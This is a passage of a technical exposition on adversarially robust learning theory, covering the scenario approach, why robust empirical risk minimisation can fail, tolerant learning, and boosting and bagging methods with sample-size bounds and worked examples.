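A semi-infinite program is convex if its objective f and all its constraint functions are convex in θ. *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions* (Shapiro, 2008) gives conditions under which at most m constraints produce the same optimal value as the full infinite set, where m is the number of parameters. Besides convexity, the main conditions are that the constraints' index set Ω is compact, that the constraint function g is continuous, and that for any m + 1 constraints some θ strictly satisfies them all. A linear classifier for images of 3,072 numbers has 3,073 parameters, so at most 3,073 perturbed images determine the optimal value, however large the training set.

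The number m comes from Helly's theorem. If every m + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in m dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. Suppose that finitely many constraints give the true optimal value. Then no θ that satisfies them all does better, so these constraints and the set of better θ have no common point. By Helly's theorem, some m + 1 of these sets have no common point either. The set of better θ must be one of them, because the constraints alone are compatible, and the remaining m are constraints that together rule out any better θ. The limit is much higher with whole-number parameters. The survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) gives 2^k(j + 1) − 1 for k whole-number and j continuous parameters, or 11,263 when there are ten of each.

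We cannot list in advance the constraints that determine the optimal value, because they depend on the solution. For example, a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin is defined by infinitely many linear constraints, each requiring points to lie on the inner side of a tangent line. The tangent at the right-hand edge alone determines how far right a point in the disc can be, and the tangent at the top determines how high. Even the correct tangent may not determine the optimal point. With the right-hand tangent alone, (1, 100) is as far right as (1, 0), but it lies outside the disc. A strictly convex objective avoids such ties. In the classifier example, the closed form shows that the worst perturbation of each image depends on the signs of the weights, which are unknown until training ends.

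Algorithms therefore build the finite list of constraints as they go. The NEOS Guide's *Discretization Methods* describes a loop that solves the problem with a finite list, checks whether the solution violates any other constraints by more than a small tolerance, and continues with a new list if it does. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021) gives conditions, including convexity and strict feasibility, under which this kind of method reaches an approximate solution in finitely many steps. But each check requires a search through all the perturbations, which is the same problem an attacker has to solve. A neural network's constraints are also not convex in its parameters, so the limit of m constraints no longer applies.

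### What randomly sampled constraints guarantee

The scenario approach avoids that search by enforcing only N constraints, drawn at random. Calafiore and Campi (2004) proposed it for convex problems in *Uncertain convex programs*. Its guarantee concerns the probability that the solution violates a new constraint drawn from the same distribution.

The reason it works is again that few constraints matter. Draw N + 1 constraints, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the others. The solution violates the missing constraint only if adding it would change the solution, and at most m of the N + 1 constraints can do that. The chance of a violation is therefore at most m/(N + 1). Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove a sharper result. The probability that the solution violates more than a share ρ of the constraints is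 at most

Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} C(N, i) ρ^i (1 − ρ)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. No general bound for convex problems can be lower, because some problems reach it exactly. With ten parameters, 2,942 samples give 99.999% confidence that the solution violates at most 1% of the constraints, and 29,513 samples reduce that share to 0.1%. The bound holds for any distribution. Control engineers still use it, for instance in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). For the linear image classifier with 3,073 parameters, the 1% guarantee takes about 330,000 randomly perturbed images.

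This is a form of probabilistic robustness, but the share is taken over all images together, so a solution can meet the 1% guarantee and still have a robust error of 100%. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates the gap with the disc, where a point can satisfy five randomly chosen tangent constraints but lie outside the disc and violate 20% of all the tangent constraints. Requiring the point to satisfy the five constraints with a margin keeps it inside the disc there.

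*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) shows that if the rate at which scores change is bounded, the share of perturbations that fail can be used to bound the worst failure. A severe failure at one perturbation means that nearby perturbations fail too, and these take up part of the perturbation set. For example, take rotations over a range of 60 degrees, with a margin that changes by at most L per degree. If 1% of the angles fail, they span 0.6 degrees in total, so the margin falls at most 0.6 L below the required level.

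By the same reasoning, the shortfall in an l-infinity ball of radius ε in n dimensions is at most 2εL · ρ^(1/n), where L is now measured per unit of l-infinity distance. The margin can change by at most 2εL between any two points of the ball. For n = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, the limit on the shortfall is 99.85% of that maximum, so knowing that 99% of perturbations are harmless gives almost no information about the worst one.

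## Why minimising robust error on the training data can fail

Suppose a learner could compute the exact robust loss of every classifier on every training example and choose the classifier that fails on the fewest. Given enough data, this method works when the adversary has finitely many perturbations, but when there are infinitely many, there are hypothesis classes for which no amount of data guarantees success, even though they are as easy to learn as thresholds for ordinary error.

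### What a robust learner must achieve

The standard definition of success is robust PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learner A robustly learns a class H if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size m that works for every data distribution D. "Works" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples S,

R_U(A(S); D) ≤ inf over h in H of R_U(h; D) + ε

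Here ε is a margin of error, not a perturbation radius. The sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on the unknown distribution D.

In the realizable case, some classifier in H has zero robust error, so the learner is required to have robust error at most ε. The agnostic case doesn't assume that such a classifier exists. If new inputs are drawn from the five points on a line in the earlier sample, the problem is realizable at any radius below 0.25, because the threshold at 4.25 labels every perturbed point correctly. From 0.25 upwards, the intervals around 4 and 4.5 meet, and every threshold fails on at least one of them.

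Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) is a proper learner, since it picks the member of H with the lowest robust error on the training examples. An improper learner may output a classifier outside H, such as a vote of several members. Adversarial training approximates RERM for neural networks.

### At most k perturbations per input

RERM works if the training data give a good estimate of the robust error of every classifier in H at once. The robust loss of each h is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to a pair (x, y), and these functions form a class with its own VC dimension. If that dimension is finite, a sample of size roughly proportional to it gives such an estimate, so RERM succeeds, as Montasser and colleagues note.

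If each input has at most k perturbations, the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most of order d log k, where d is the VC dimension of the classifier class. Any m examples have at most mk perturbed versions between them, and a classifier's labels on these versions determine its robust loss on all m examples. The class can label mk points in at most about (emk/d)^d ways, so it produces at most that many patterns of robust loss. Shattering the m examples requires 2^m patterns. Since 2^m grows much faster in m than (emk/d)^d, m cannot exceed a constant multiple of d log k.

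For example, let d = 1 and k = 11, as with ten filters and the original photograph. A class of VC dimension 1 can label the 11m points from m examples in at most 11m + 1 ways. This limit is 67 for six examples, which need 64 patterns to be shattered, and 78 for seven examples, which need 128. The robust loss can therefore shatter at most six examples.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, turn this count into a sample size for RERM. In the realizable case it is of order d log k / ε, with an extra factor of log(1/ε) and a term for δ. In the agnostic case, as Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, states it, the order is d log k / ε². The logarithm makes even huge perturbation sets look manageable, at least in terms of data:

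| Perturbation set | Members k | log₂ k |
|---|---|---|
| Ten filters and the original | 11 | 3.5 |
| Pairs of masks in PatchCleanser | 666 | 9.4 |
| Variants of a median IMDB review | about 10^31 | 103 |
| Stored 32 × 32 colour images within 8/255 | about 10^3780 | about 12,600 |

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, has since removed the log k factor in the realizable case, but by using a vote of several RERM classifiers instead of a single one.

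### Training on every perturbed copy

These bounds assume that the learner can carry out RERM, which minimises the number of training examples with at least one mislabelled perturbed copy. Ordinary training software instead minimises the number of mislabelled points. One way to use such software is to add every perturbed copy to the training data and minimise the ordinary error. This finds a classifier with zero robust training error if one exists. Otherwise, the classifier it finds can have a robust training error far above the minimum.

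The earlier masking example from Ahmadi and colleagues shows how badly ordinary training can fail. With n positive and n negative inputs and n copies of each, ordinary training calls the point 0 negative because this mislabels only n − 1 copies, one from each of n − 1 positive inputs. Calling it positive would mislabel n copies, all from a single negative input. The robust error is therefore (n − 1)/(2n) instead of 1/(2n). As n grows, the first approaches one half and the second approaches zero.

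Feige, Mansour and Schapire published an algorithm in 2015 that avoids this trap while still using only ordinary training. It resembles the game between a learner and a regulator, but with a separate regulator for each training example:

1. Give every training example the same total weight, split equally among its k perturbed copies.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted copies.
3. Multiply the weight of each copy that this classifier mislabels by 1 + η, for some step size η. Then rescale the weights within each example so that its total is the same as before.
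4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and output the majority vote of the T classifiers.

The rescaling in step 3 solves the example. Let n = 100 and η = 0.1, and give each input a total weight of 1, so each copy starts at 0.01. In the first round, calling 0 negative mislabels a total weight of 0.99 and calling it positive mislabels a total weight of 1, so the learner wrongly calls it negative. The algorithm then raises the weight of the 99 positive copies at 0. After rescaling, each weighs 1.1/100.1, and together they weigh 1.09. In the second round the learner therefore calls 0 positive. This mislabels every copy of the one negative input, but multiplying all their weights by the same factor and rescaling leaves them unchanged. Their total weight stays at 1, so the learner calls 0 positive in every later round and the vote reaches the best possible robust error, 0.5%.

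Ahmadi and colleagues prove a general guarantee for this algorithm. Let V be the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class. With enough training data, T = 32 ln k / ε² rounds produce a vote whose robust error on new inputs is at most 2V + ε, with high probability. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 14,700 rounds. The factor of 2 again comes from the vote.

A vote of T classifiers requires more data than a single classifier, because such votes can label a sample in many more ways. The bound on the sample size is of order d (ln k)² / ε⁴, up to a logarithm. Feige, Mansour and Schapire's own guarantee has no factor of 2, but it concerns a weaker adversary, who must choose the perturbation before the learner picks one of the T classifiers at random. Against that adversary, Attias and colleagues give a sample size of order kd/ε², up to logarithms, which grows more slowly as ε shrinks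 but is proportional to k.

### A class that is simple to learn but not robustly

All these bounds are infinite when k is infinite. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class for which RERM itself fails, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proofs. A version of their construction with two inputs can be laid out on a line.

Let the inputs be 0 and 10, and let the adversary move each by up to 1. The two perturbation sets are then the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11, which do not overlap. The correct label is 1 throughout. The class has four classifiers, each of which gives label 1 to every number except those on its own short list:

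| Classifier | Mislabelled points | Robust loss at 0 | Robust loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 10.2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 and 10.4 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1, so the robust loss shatters the two examples. The class itself has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need one classifier that mislabels both and another that mislabels only the first. The first point would then be on two lists, but no point is on more than one list. D needs points of its own because if it reused 0.2 and 10.2, the class would shatter those two points and have VC dimension 2.

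The same construction works for any number m of inputs with non-overlapping perturbation sets. Each of the 2^m combinations of inputs has its own classifier, which fails on exactly those inputs. In the perturbation set of each input in its combination, the classifier misclassifies one point that no other classifier misclassifies. The VC dimension is still 1, but the robust loss shatters all m examples. Each input belongs to half of the combinations, so its perturbation set must contain 2^(m−1) of these points, besides the input itself. That is two points for m = 2 and 524,288 for m = 20.

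An interval can contain any number of points, so m has no limit. If each perturbation set has at most k members, the construction stops at about m = log₂ k. With 11 members per set, it can reach m = 4, which requires eight special points, but not m = 5, which requires sixteen. Montasser and colleagues conclude from the same construction that the sample size proper learners need sometimes includes a factor of at least log k.

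### Why no proper learner succeeds

Learning can still be possible when the robust loss is rich. In the table above, for example, a learner could always output A. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove the good classifiers. For a sample of size m, they take 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of these inputs, and the learner isn't told which. One of the remaining classifiers fails only on the m inputs that never occur, so the problem is realizable.

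With m = 100, there are 300 inputs, of which 200 can occur. The learner sees at most 100 of these in a sample of 100. It must output a classifier that fails on 100 inputs, and its best choice is one that fails only on unseen inputs, which has zero robust error on the training sample. At least half of the unseen inputs can occur, but the learner can't tell from the sample which ones. On average over the possible distributions, at least 50 of the 100 failures are therefore on inputs that can occur, so the average robust error is at least 50/200, or 1/4.

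Since the average over distributions is at least 1/4, there is some distribution for which the expected robust error is at least 1/4. The supporting lemma turns this into a statement about probability. If the robust error exceeded 1/8 with a probability p below 1/7, its average would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is less than 1/4. So, for every proper learner, there is a distribution on which the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (These classifiers fail on at most half of the inputs that occur, so the same calculation with 1/2 as the maximum error raises the probability to 1/3.)

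This class is built to make proper learners fail at a single sample size, m. To cover every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all m, constructing them so that the classifiers built for one m fail on the inputs built for any other. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but they prove that no proper learner, including RERM, can robustly learn it, even in the realizable case.

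On any one of the distributions above, a large enough sample contains all 2m inputs, and RERM then finds a classifier with zero robust error. But for every sample size there is another distribution for which that size is too small, so no sample size guarantees low robust error on all distributions. A class of VC dimension 1 never has this problem with ordinary error.

The failure also depends on the learner being proper, meaning that it must output a classifier from the class. No two classifiers in the class for a given m mislabel the same point, so a majority vote of any three of them labels every perturbation correctly.

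### How artificial the counterexample is

Minimising robust error on the training data can also fail for natural classes, not just for classifiers with isolated wrong points, which no one would design. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin, with the same constants, 1/7 and 1/8.

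In two dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues start from a circle slightly larger than W, where the correct label is negative. Every boundary in the class crosses the circle, so every classifier labels some part of it positive, but for some classifiers that part is only a tiny arc. The construction divides the circle into patches, one for every group of m inputs out of 3m. Each input's perturbation set consists of all the patches whose groups include that input. A classifier that mislabels any part of a patch therefore fails on every input in that patch's group, and for each group some classifier fails on that group alone. With m = 2, there are six inputs and 15 patches, and each input's perturbation set consists of five patches.

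Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such perturbation sets are unlikely to occur in practice. Their construction combines these sets with ordinary classifiers, while the 2019 construction uses ordinary balls but unusual classifiers. When both the classifiers and the perturbation sets are ordinary, as with linear classifiers and balls of a fixed radius, RERM works with about as much data as ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the failure occurs for any neural network architecture of practical interest.

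The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to stored images, because their perturbation sets are finite. But the bound that replaces it has a factor of about 12,600 for a small colour image, and the construction shows that proper learners can need a factor of that order.

Schmidt and co-workers measured a large gap in real networks between robust error on training data and on new data. This gap is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence that the theorem explains it. They also showed that when two classes follow spherical Gaussian distributions in n dimensions, ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √n / log n. That lower bound also applies to improper learners, so a shortage of data is a simpler possible cause of part of the gap.

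### When the robust loss stays simple

RERM is safe whenever the robust loss has finite VC dimension, and two cases are well understood. One is finite perturbation sets. The other is linear classifiers with balls of a fixed radius r, where the closed form for the worst perturbation explains the result. A linear classifier fails somewhere in the ball around x roughly when

y(w · x) + yb − r‖w‖ ≤ 0

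where y is +1 or −1 and ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights that matches the ball. The left side is a weighted sum of the n numbers in yx, the number y and the constant 1. The robust loss is therefore itself a linear rule in n + 2 quantities, and its VC dimension is at most n + 2. The linear classifiers themselves have VC dimension n + 1, so the adversary adds almost nothing.

An adversary can even make a class simpler. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension, and an adversary who can replace any input with any other. Every classifier that uses both labels then fails on every example, so only "always positive" and "always negative" are worth considering. In the realizable case, a single training example is enough to tell which of them is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that bounding the VC dimension of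 the robust loss is usually difficult beyond such special cases.

### Comparing with a slightly larger perturbation set

Another way out is to ask for less. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced a definition with two perturbation sets for each input: the actual set U(x), on which the learner is judged, and a larger reference set V(x), on which the best classifier in H is judged. A tolerant learner must achieve

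R_U(A(S); D) ≤ inf over h in H of R_V(h; D) + ε

Typically U(x) is a ball of radius r and V(x) is a ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. The justification is that nobody knows the right radius exactly, so a user who wants robustness at r should hardly care about the difference between r and 1.1r.

That is reasonable if the best robust error changes little between the two radii, but this error can jump. In the five-point example at r = 0.24, the threshold at 4.25 has zero robust error. With γ = 0.1, the reference radius is 0.264, where every threshold fails on at least one of the five points. A tolerant learner may then have a robust error of 0.2 + ε at radius 0.24, where zero is possible.

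In return, the learner can be much simpler. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, propose one for the case where some classifier has zero robust error on the reference sets:

1. Run RERM with the larger sets V(x) to find a classifier h.
2. To label an input z, output the label that h gives to the larger part of the ball of radius γr around z.

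The second step, called smoothing, removes the isolated mistakes that the 2019 construction relies on. Classifier D mislabels 0.4 and 10.4, but these points have no length, so the smoothed version of D gives label 1 to every number on the line.

The proof uses a finite set of perturbations, although the algorithm never has to list them. Suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels some z in U(x). Then h mislabels at least half of the ball of radius γr around z, and this small ball lies entirely inside V(x). The mislabelled part therefore takes up at least a share

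s = ½ (γ/(1 + γ))^n

of the volume of V(x), where n is the number of dimensions. By standard VC theory, some set of about d/s points in V(x) contains a point from every region of that size that a classifier in H can mislabel. It is enough for h to be right on those points, so the problem has only k ≈ d/s perturbations per input. Putting this k into the bound d log k / ε gives a sample size of order

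d (log d + n log(1 + 1/γ)) / ε

For an image of 3,072 numbers and γ = 0.1, the share s is about 10^−3200, so k is extremely large, but its logarithm is only about 7,400 plus log d. A finite cover can therefore be far too large to search and still give a finite bound on the amount of data needed.

Proper learning can fail even with tolerance. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for every radius, every dimension and every upper limit on γ, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn with any tolerance up to that limit. This holds for ordinary Euclidean balls, even when some classifier in the class has zero robust error on the reference sets. In general, a learner must therefore be able to output a classifier outside H, which theirs does by smoothing. They call their learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed member of H.

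Proper learners succeed with tolerance if the class is regular. Roughly, this means that every input lies in some ball to which the classifier gives a single label, which rules out isolated wrong points. For regular classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a tolerant version of RERM works for perturbation sets of any shape, with a sample size of order dn/ε² up to logarithmic factors. Raman and colleagues instead compare the learner's error on a smaller perturbation set with the best classifier's error on the full set. They similarly require that a classifier that fails on one perturbation in the smaller set also fails on a small ball of perturbations in the full set.

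These methods also need RERM or something close to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that some classes require on the order of (D/γ)^n draws if the learner can only draw random members of each perturbation set, where D is the diameter of the sets and γ is now an absolute distance. When the sets are ten times as wide as the tolerance, that is 10^n draws, too many to be practical for images. With access to RERM, the vote in Montasser's 2026 paper needs only on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable case, with no tolerance and no dependence on the dimension.

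## How a vote of classifiers learns against any perturbation set

A majority vote can be robust at an input where none of its members is. Suppose the perturbation set is the interval from −1 to 1, the correct label is 1 throughout, and three classifiers each mislabel a single number, the first 0.2, the second 0.4 and the third 0.6. An adversary can fool any one of them, so each has a robust loss of 1. No two of them mislabel the same number, so their majority vote is correct on the whole interval.

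If all three mislabelled 0.2, the vote would fail too. Voting helps only when the members err on different perturbations, so a learner needs a way to ensure that they do.

### Swapping the supremum and the average

Suppose a learner runs RERM on many independent samples of m examples, and let f_S be the classifier it gets from sample S. The average robust error of these classifiers is

E_(x,y) [ E_S [ sup_{z ∈ U(x)} 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ] ]

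The supremum is inside the average over S, so the adversary picks a new perturbation for each classifier. For the class that defeats all proper learners, there is a distribution at every sample size that keeps this quantity above a fixed constant. Montasser, in his 2026 paper on bagging, swaps the two operations:

E_(x,y) [ sup_{z ∈ U(x)} P_S( f_S(z) ≠ y ) ]

Now the adversary must choose one perturbation per input and use it against all the classifiers. At the input with three classifiers, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 1/3. Montasser proves that, for any perturbation set, the second quantity is at most of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor, if some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

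The perturbation that fools the largest share of classifiers depends on the data distribution and the learning rule, but not on any particular training sample. The adversary's choices therefore form a single selection map, fixed before anyone draws a sample. Learning against one fixed map is ordinary learning on altered inputs, and the VC dimension is still at most d. Each f_S is right on every perturbation of the examples in S, including the ones the map selects, so standard theory bounds its error on new examples altered by the same map. The family of all selection maps is too rich for a sample to represent, but the proof needs the bound for only this one.

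Taking a vote at most doubles this quantity, so if it is 0.01, the vote fails on at most 2% of examples.

### Sorting perturbations into finitely many types

Montasser and colleagues gave the first proof, in 2019, that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable whatever the perturbation set. In the realizable case, their learner works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, which is proportional to d. The resulting classifiers form a finite pool.
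2. Sort all perturbations of all training examples into types. Two perturbations with the same correct label belong to one type if every classifier in the pool labels them alike. Keep one representative of each type.
3. Put weights on the representatives and pick a classifier from the pool whose weighted error is below 1/3. Shift weight towards the representatives it mislabels, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every representative, and output their vote.

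The third step is boosting, a standard way of combining mediocre classifiers into a good one. Boosting can always continue because, whatever the weights, the pool contains a classifier with a weighted error below 1/3. For any weights, there is a small set of representatives such that every classifier in H that is right on all of them has a weighted error below 1/3. These representatives are perturbations of a few training examples. The pool contains a classifier that RERM trained on those examples, and it is right on all their perturbations, including the representatives.

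The second step replaces the infinite set of perturbations with a finite set of representatives. For example, a pool of three thresholds at 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 sorts numbers into four types. All numbers from 4.1 up to 4.2 get the same three labels, so any vote of these thresholds gives them the same label. A vote that is right on one representative of each type is right on every perturbation of every training example.

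Unlike a cover, this reduction needs no margin and no limit on how fast scores change. But it is valid only for votes of classifiers in the pool. A classifier from outside the pool may label a representative correctly and still fail on another perturbation of the same type. The pool and the types depend on the training sample, so nobody can list the representatives in advance. Finding a representative of every type also requires a search through the perturbation sets.

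The number of types depends on the dual VC dimension, d*, which is the largest number of classifiers in H such that each possible combination of their labels occurs on some input. For thresholds it is 1, because no number is both below the lower of two thresholds and above the higher one. With a pool of P classifiers, there are at most about (eP/d*)^(d*) types of perturbation for each label. For linear classifiers d* is about as large as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

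Montasser and colleagues then reduce the vote to about d* classifiers. Since RERM trained each one on about d examples, about d · d* examples determine the whole vote. A classifier determined by so few examples cannot overfit the rest of the sample by much, so the required sample size is of order d · d*/ε, up to logarithms. If d = 10, d · d* can be as large as 20,470. The computational demand is even greater, since with 1,000 training examples and subsets of ten, the pool requires 2.6 × 10^23 runs of RERM.

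### Which classes are robustly learnable

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. For example, linear classifiers on inputs with infinitely many features have infinite VC dimension. If an adversary can change all but the first 20 features at will, a learner can still succeed by using only those 20, with a number of examples proportional to the number of features it uses.

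*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives an exact criterion for robust learnability, based on a "global one-inclusion graph". Each node is a set of m labelled examples that some classifier in H labels robustly. An edge joins two nodes if they share m − 1 examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels and a perturbation z in common. A learner that has seen the shared examples and receives z cannot tell which of the two inputs z came from, so it has to guess the label.

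Choosing a direction for every edge determines all these guesses. At each node, the examples on which the learner fails when trained on the others are those with at least one edge pointing away from the node. If there are at most r such examples at every node, the learner's expected robust error is at most r/m. When the directions are chosen to make the largest such count as small as possible, the learner's worst-case expected error with 2m − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with m.

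The graph also defines a dimension, which is the largest m for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the edges leaves some node with a count of at least m/3. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and the required sample size is proportional to it, up to logarithms. This characterization does not provide a practical algorithm, because the graph contains every possible robustly labelled dataset. In 2022 Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times d, which would remove d* from the sample size. Montasser's bagging result proves this.

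The 2022 paper also identifies a limit on learners that know the perturbation sets of their training examples but not those of other inputs. Its construction has 3m pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, with a point between them that belongs to the perturbation set of only one. The class can label these middle points in every way. A learner that sees m examples misses at least two thirds of the pairs and can only guess the labels of their middle points, so its average robust error is at least 1/6. In this construction, a learner that knows U everywhere needs no training data. The limit applies to votes of RERM classifiers, but the construction requires an infinite VC dimension, and the guarantees for bagging assume a finite one.

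### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, is a method from the 1990s that trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combines the results. Montasser applies it to RERM:

1. Pick a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and take the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these with replacement. Some appear several times, and each is left out with a probability of about 37%.
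3. Run RERM on the resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps a number of times proportional to d* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough. Unlike the 2019 bound, this one does not depend on d*.

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same bound with a simpler kind of resampling, which they call binomial bagging. It keeps or drops each training example by a coin flip, then runs RERM on the examples kept. The full method runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample and takes a vote of the resulting classifiers.

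### Why at most 60d examples can fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the realizable case mostly by counting. Given m examples that some classifier in H labels robustly, they remove each example in turn, build the full vote from the others, and test whether that vote is right on every perturbation of the removed example. They prove that the number of failures is at most 60d. A new example is no different from a removed one, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an expected robust error of at most 60d/m.

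For each failure i, we fix one perturbation z_i that the vote without example i mislabels. The rest of the proof uses only these q points, so it does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets.

The vote is wrong at z_i, so at least half of the subsets that omit example i produce classifiers that are wrong there. Half of all subsets omit example i, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at at least q/4 of the q points.

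It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points. If the share were smaller, the average would be below

(1/16) · q + (15/16) · (q/5) = q/4

The error pattern of a classifier is the list of points z_i at which it is wrong. If q is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns on q points. Therefore, at least one pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least a fraction 1/(16 (eq/d)^d) of all subsets.

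But a classifier trained by RERM is right on every perturbation of every example it kept. It can be wrong at z_i only if its subset omitted example i. All the subsets behind this one pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and the chance that coin flips do so is at most 2^(−q/5). The two bounds on the share are compatible only if

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so 60 failures are impossible. Beyond q = 60, the left side grows faster than the right, and the same comparison works for every larger d.

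The argument also explains why the voters are unlikely to all make the same mistakes. Many identical classifiers would require many subsets that all omit the same examples, and random halves of a sample rarely do. RERM chooses its classifier from one half of the data without access to the other, so it cannot confine its errors to examples that appear in neither half.

This proof bounds the expected error. To make the guarantee hold with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote from the first t examples for each t from m/4 to m − 1, and then take a vote of these votes.

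### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, a classifier may fail on an example it kept, so an error on an example no longer proves that the example was omitted. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the number of errors on kept and omitted examples. Let r be the lowest number of robust errors that any classifier in H makes on the sample. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than that best classifier, which makes r/2 there on average. RERM can make more errors on the omitted examples than on the kept ones, but the difference is at most about order √(dm), because VC dimension d limits how closely a classifier's errors can match the random choice of which examples to omit.

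Each removed example has a perturbation that fools the largest share of the classifiers trained without that example. These shares add up to at most r plus a term of order √(dm). A majority vote fails on any example whose share reaches one half, so it could fail on about 2r examples, twice as many as the best classifier.

A learned threshold avoids this factor of 2. Let the score of an input be the share of classifiers that give it label 1, and suppose the learner outputs 1 when the score is at least u. An example with label 0 fails if the highest score in its perturbation set is at least u. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of failure equals that highest score, which is the largest share of classifiers that one perturbation fools. An example with label 1 fails if the lowest score in its perturbation set is below u, and the probability of this is again the largest share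 that one perturbation fools. The average number of failures over u is therefore the sum of these shares over the examples, and some value of u does at least as well as the average. The learner sets aside a third of the data and chooses the u with the lowest robust error on it.

Let R* be the lowest robust error in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust error is at most

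R* + C ( √(R* (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

for some constant C. With d + log(1/δ) = 20 and m = 20,000, the part in brackets is 0.021 if R* = 0.4 but only 0.004 if R* = 0.01. In the worst case, the sample size is of order d/ε². Montasser's version of this result has an extra factor of log² m.

No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, because the same lower bounds already apply to ordinary learning, the special case where U(x) contains only x.

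### How many classifiers the vote needs

For 1,000 examples, the full vote has 2^1000 members, or about 10^301. A random sample of them can approximate the full vote. At any single input, 100 randomly chosen members estimate the share of all members that give label 1 to within about five percentage points. But the adversary can choose from infinitely many inputs, so the same sample must give accurate estimates at all of them.

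The dual VC dimension, d*, makes this possible. In fairness auditing, a sample of people can give good estimates for infinitely many groups at once if the family of groups has a finite VC dimension. Here we sample classifiers instead of people, and each input defines the group of classifiers that give it label 1. This family of groups has VC dimension d*, so with probability at least 1 − η, a random sample of order (d* + log(1/η))/τ² classifiers estimates the share that give label 1 to within τ at every input.

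An accuracy of τ = 1/4 is enough. The counting proof still limits the failures to a constant times d if a failure means that at least a quarter of the voters, rather than half, are wrong at some perturbation. On all other examples, fewer than a quarter are wrong at every perturbation, so the smaller vote still has a correct majority.

| Learner | Examples if some classifier is perfect | Examples in general | RERM runs if some classifier is perfect |
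|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2019) | d · d*/ε | d · d*/ε² | m^d |
| Bagging with replacement (2026) | d/ε | d/ε² | d* |
| Binomial bagging (2026) | d/ε | d/ε² | m(d* + log m) |

The table leaves out constants, the terms for δ and, for the first two learners, some logarithms. Both kinds of bagging can run RERM on all the resamples in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before.

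For ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough whatever the value of d. Montasser proves that no fixed number of RERM runs is enough for robust learning. For every d and every sample size m, he constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that runs RERM at most d* − 1 times can, with probability at least 1/3, have robust error above 1/5, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs.

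The case d = 1 has d* = 3, so two runs must be too few. Suppose RERM has returned classifiers F and G. The construction contains two points on which the labels are as follows:

| | Point P, correct label 1 | Point Q, correct label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 |
| Every other classifier | 1 | 0 |

F gives P and Q the same label, and so does G, so no combination of F and G can tell the two points apart, even if the learner can output something other than a vote. Adding any third classifier solves the problem, because two of the three are then right at each point.

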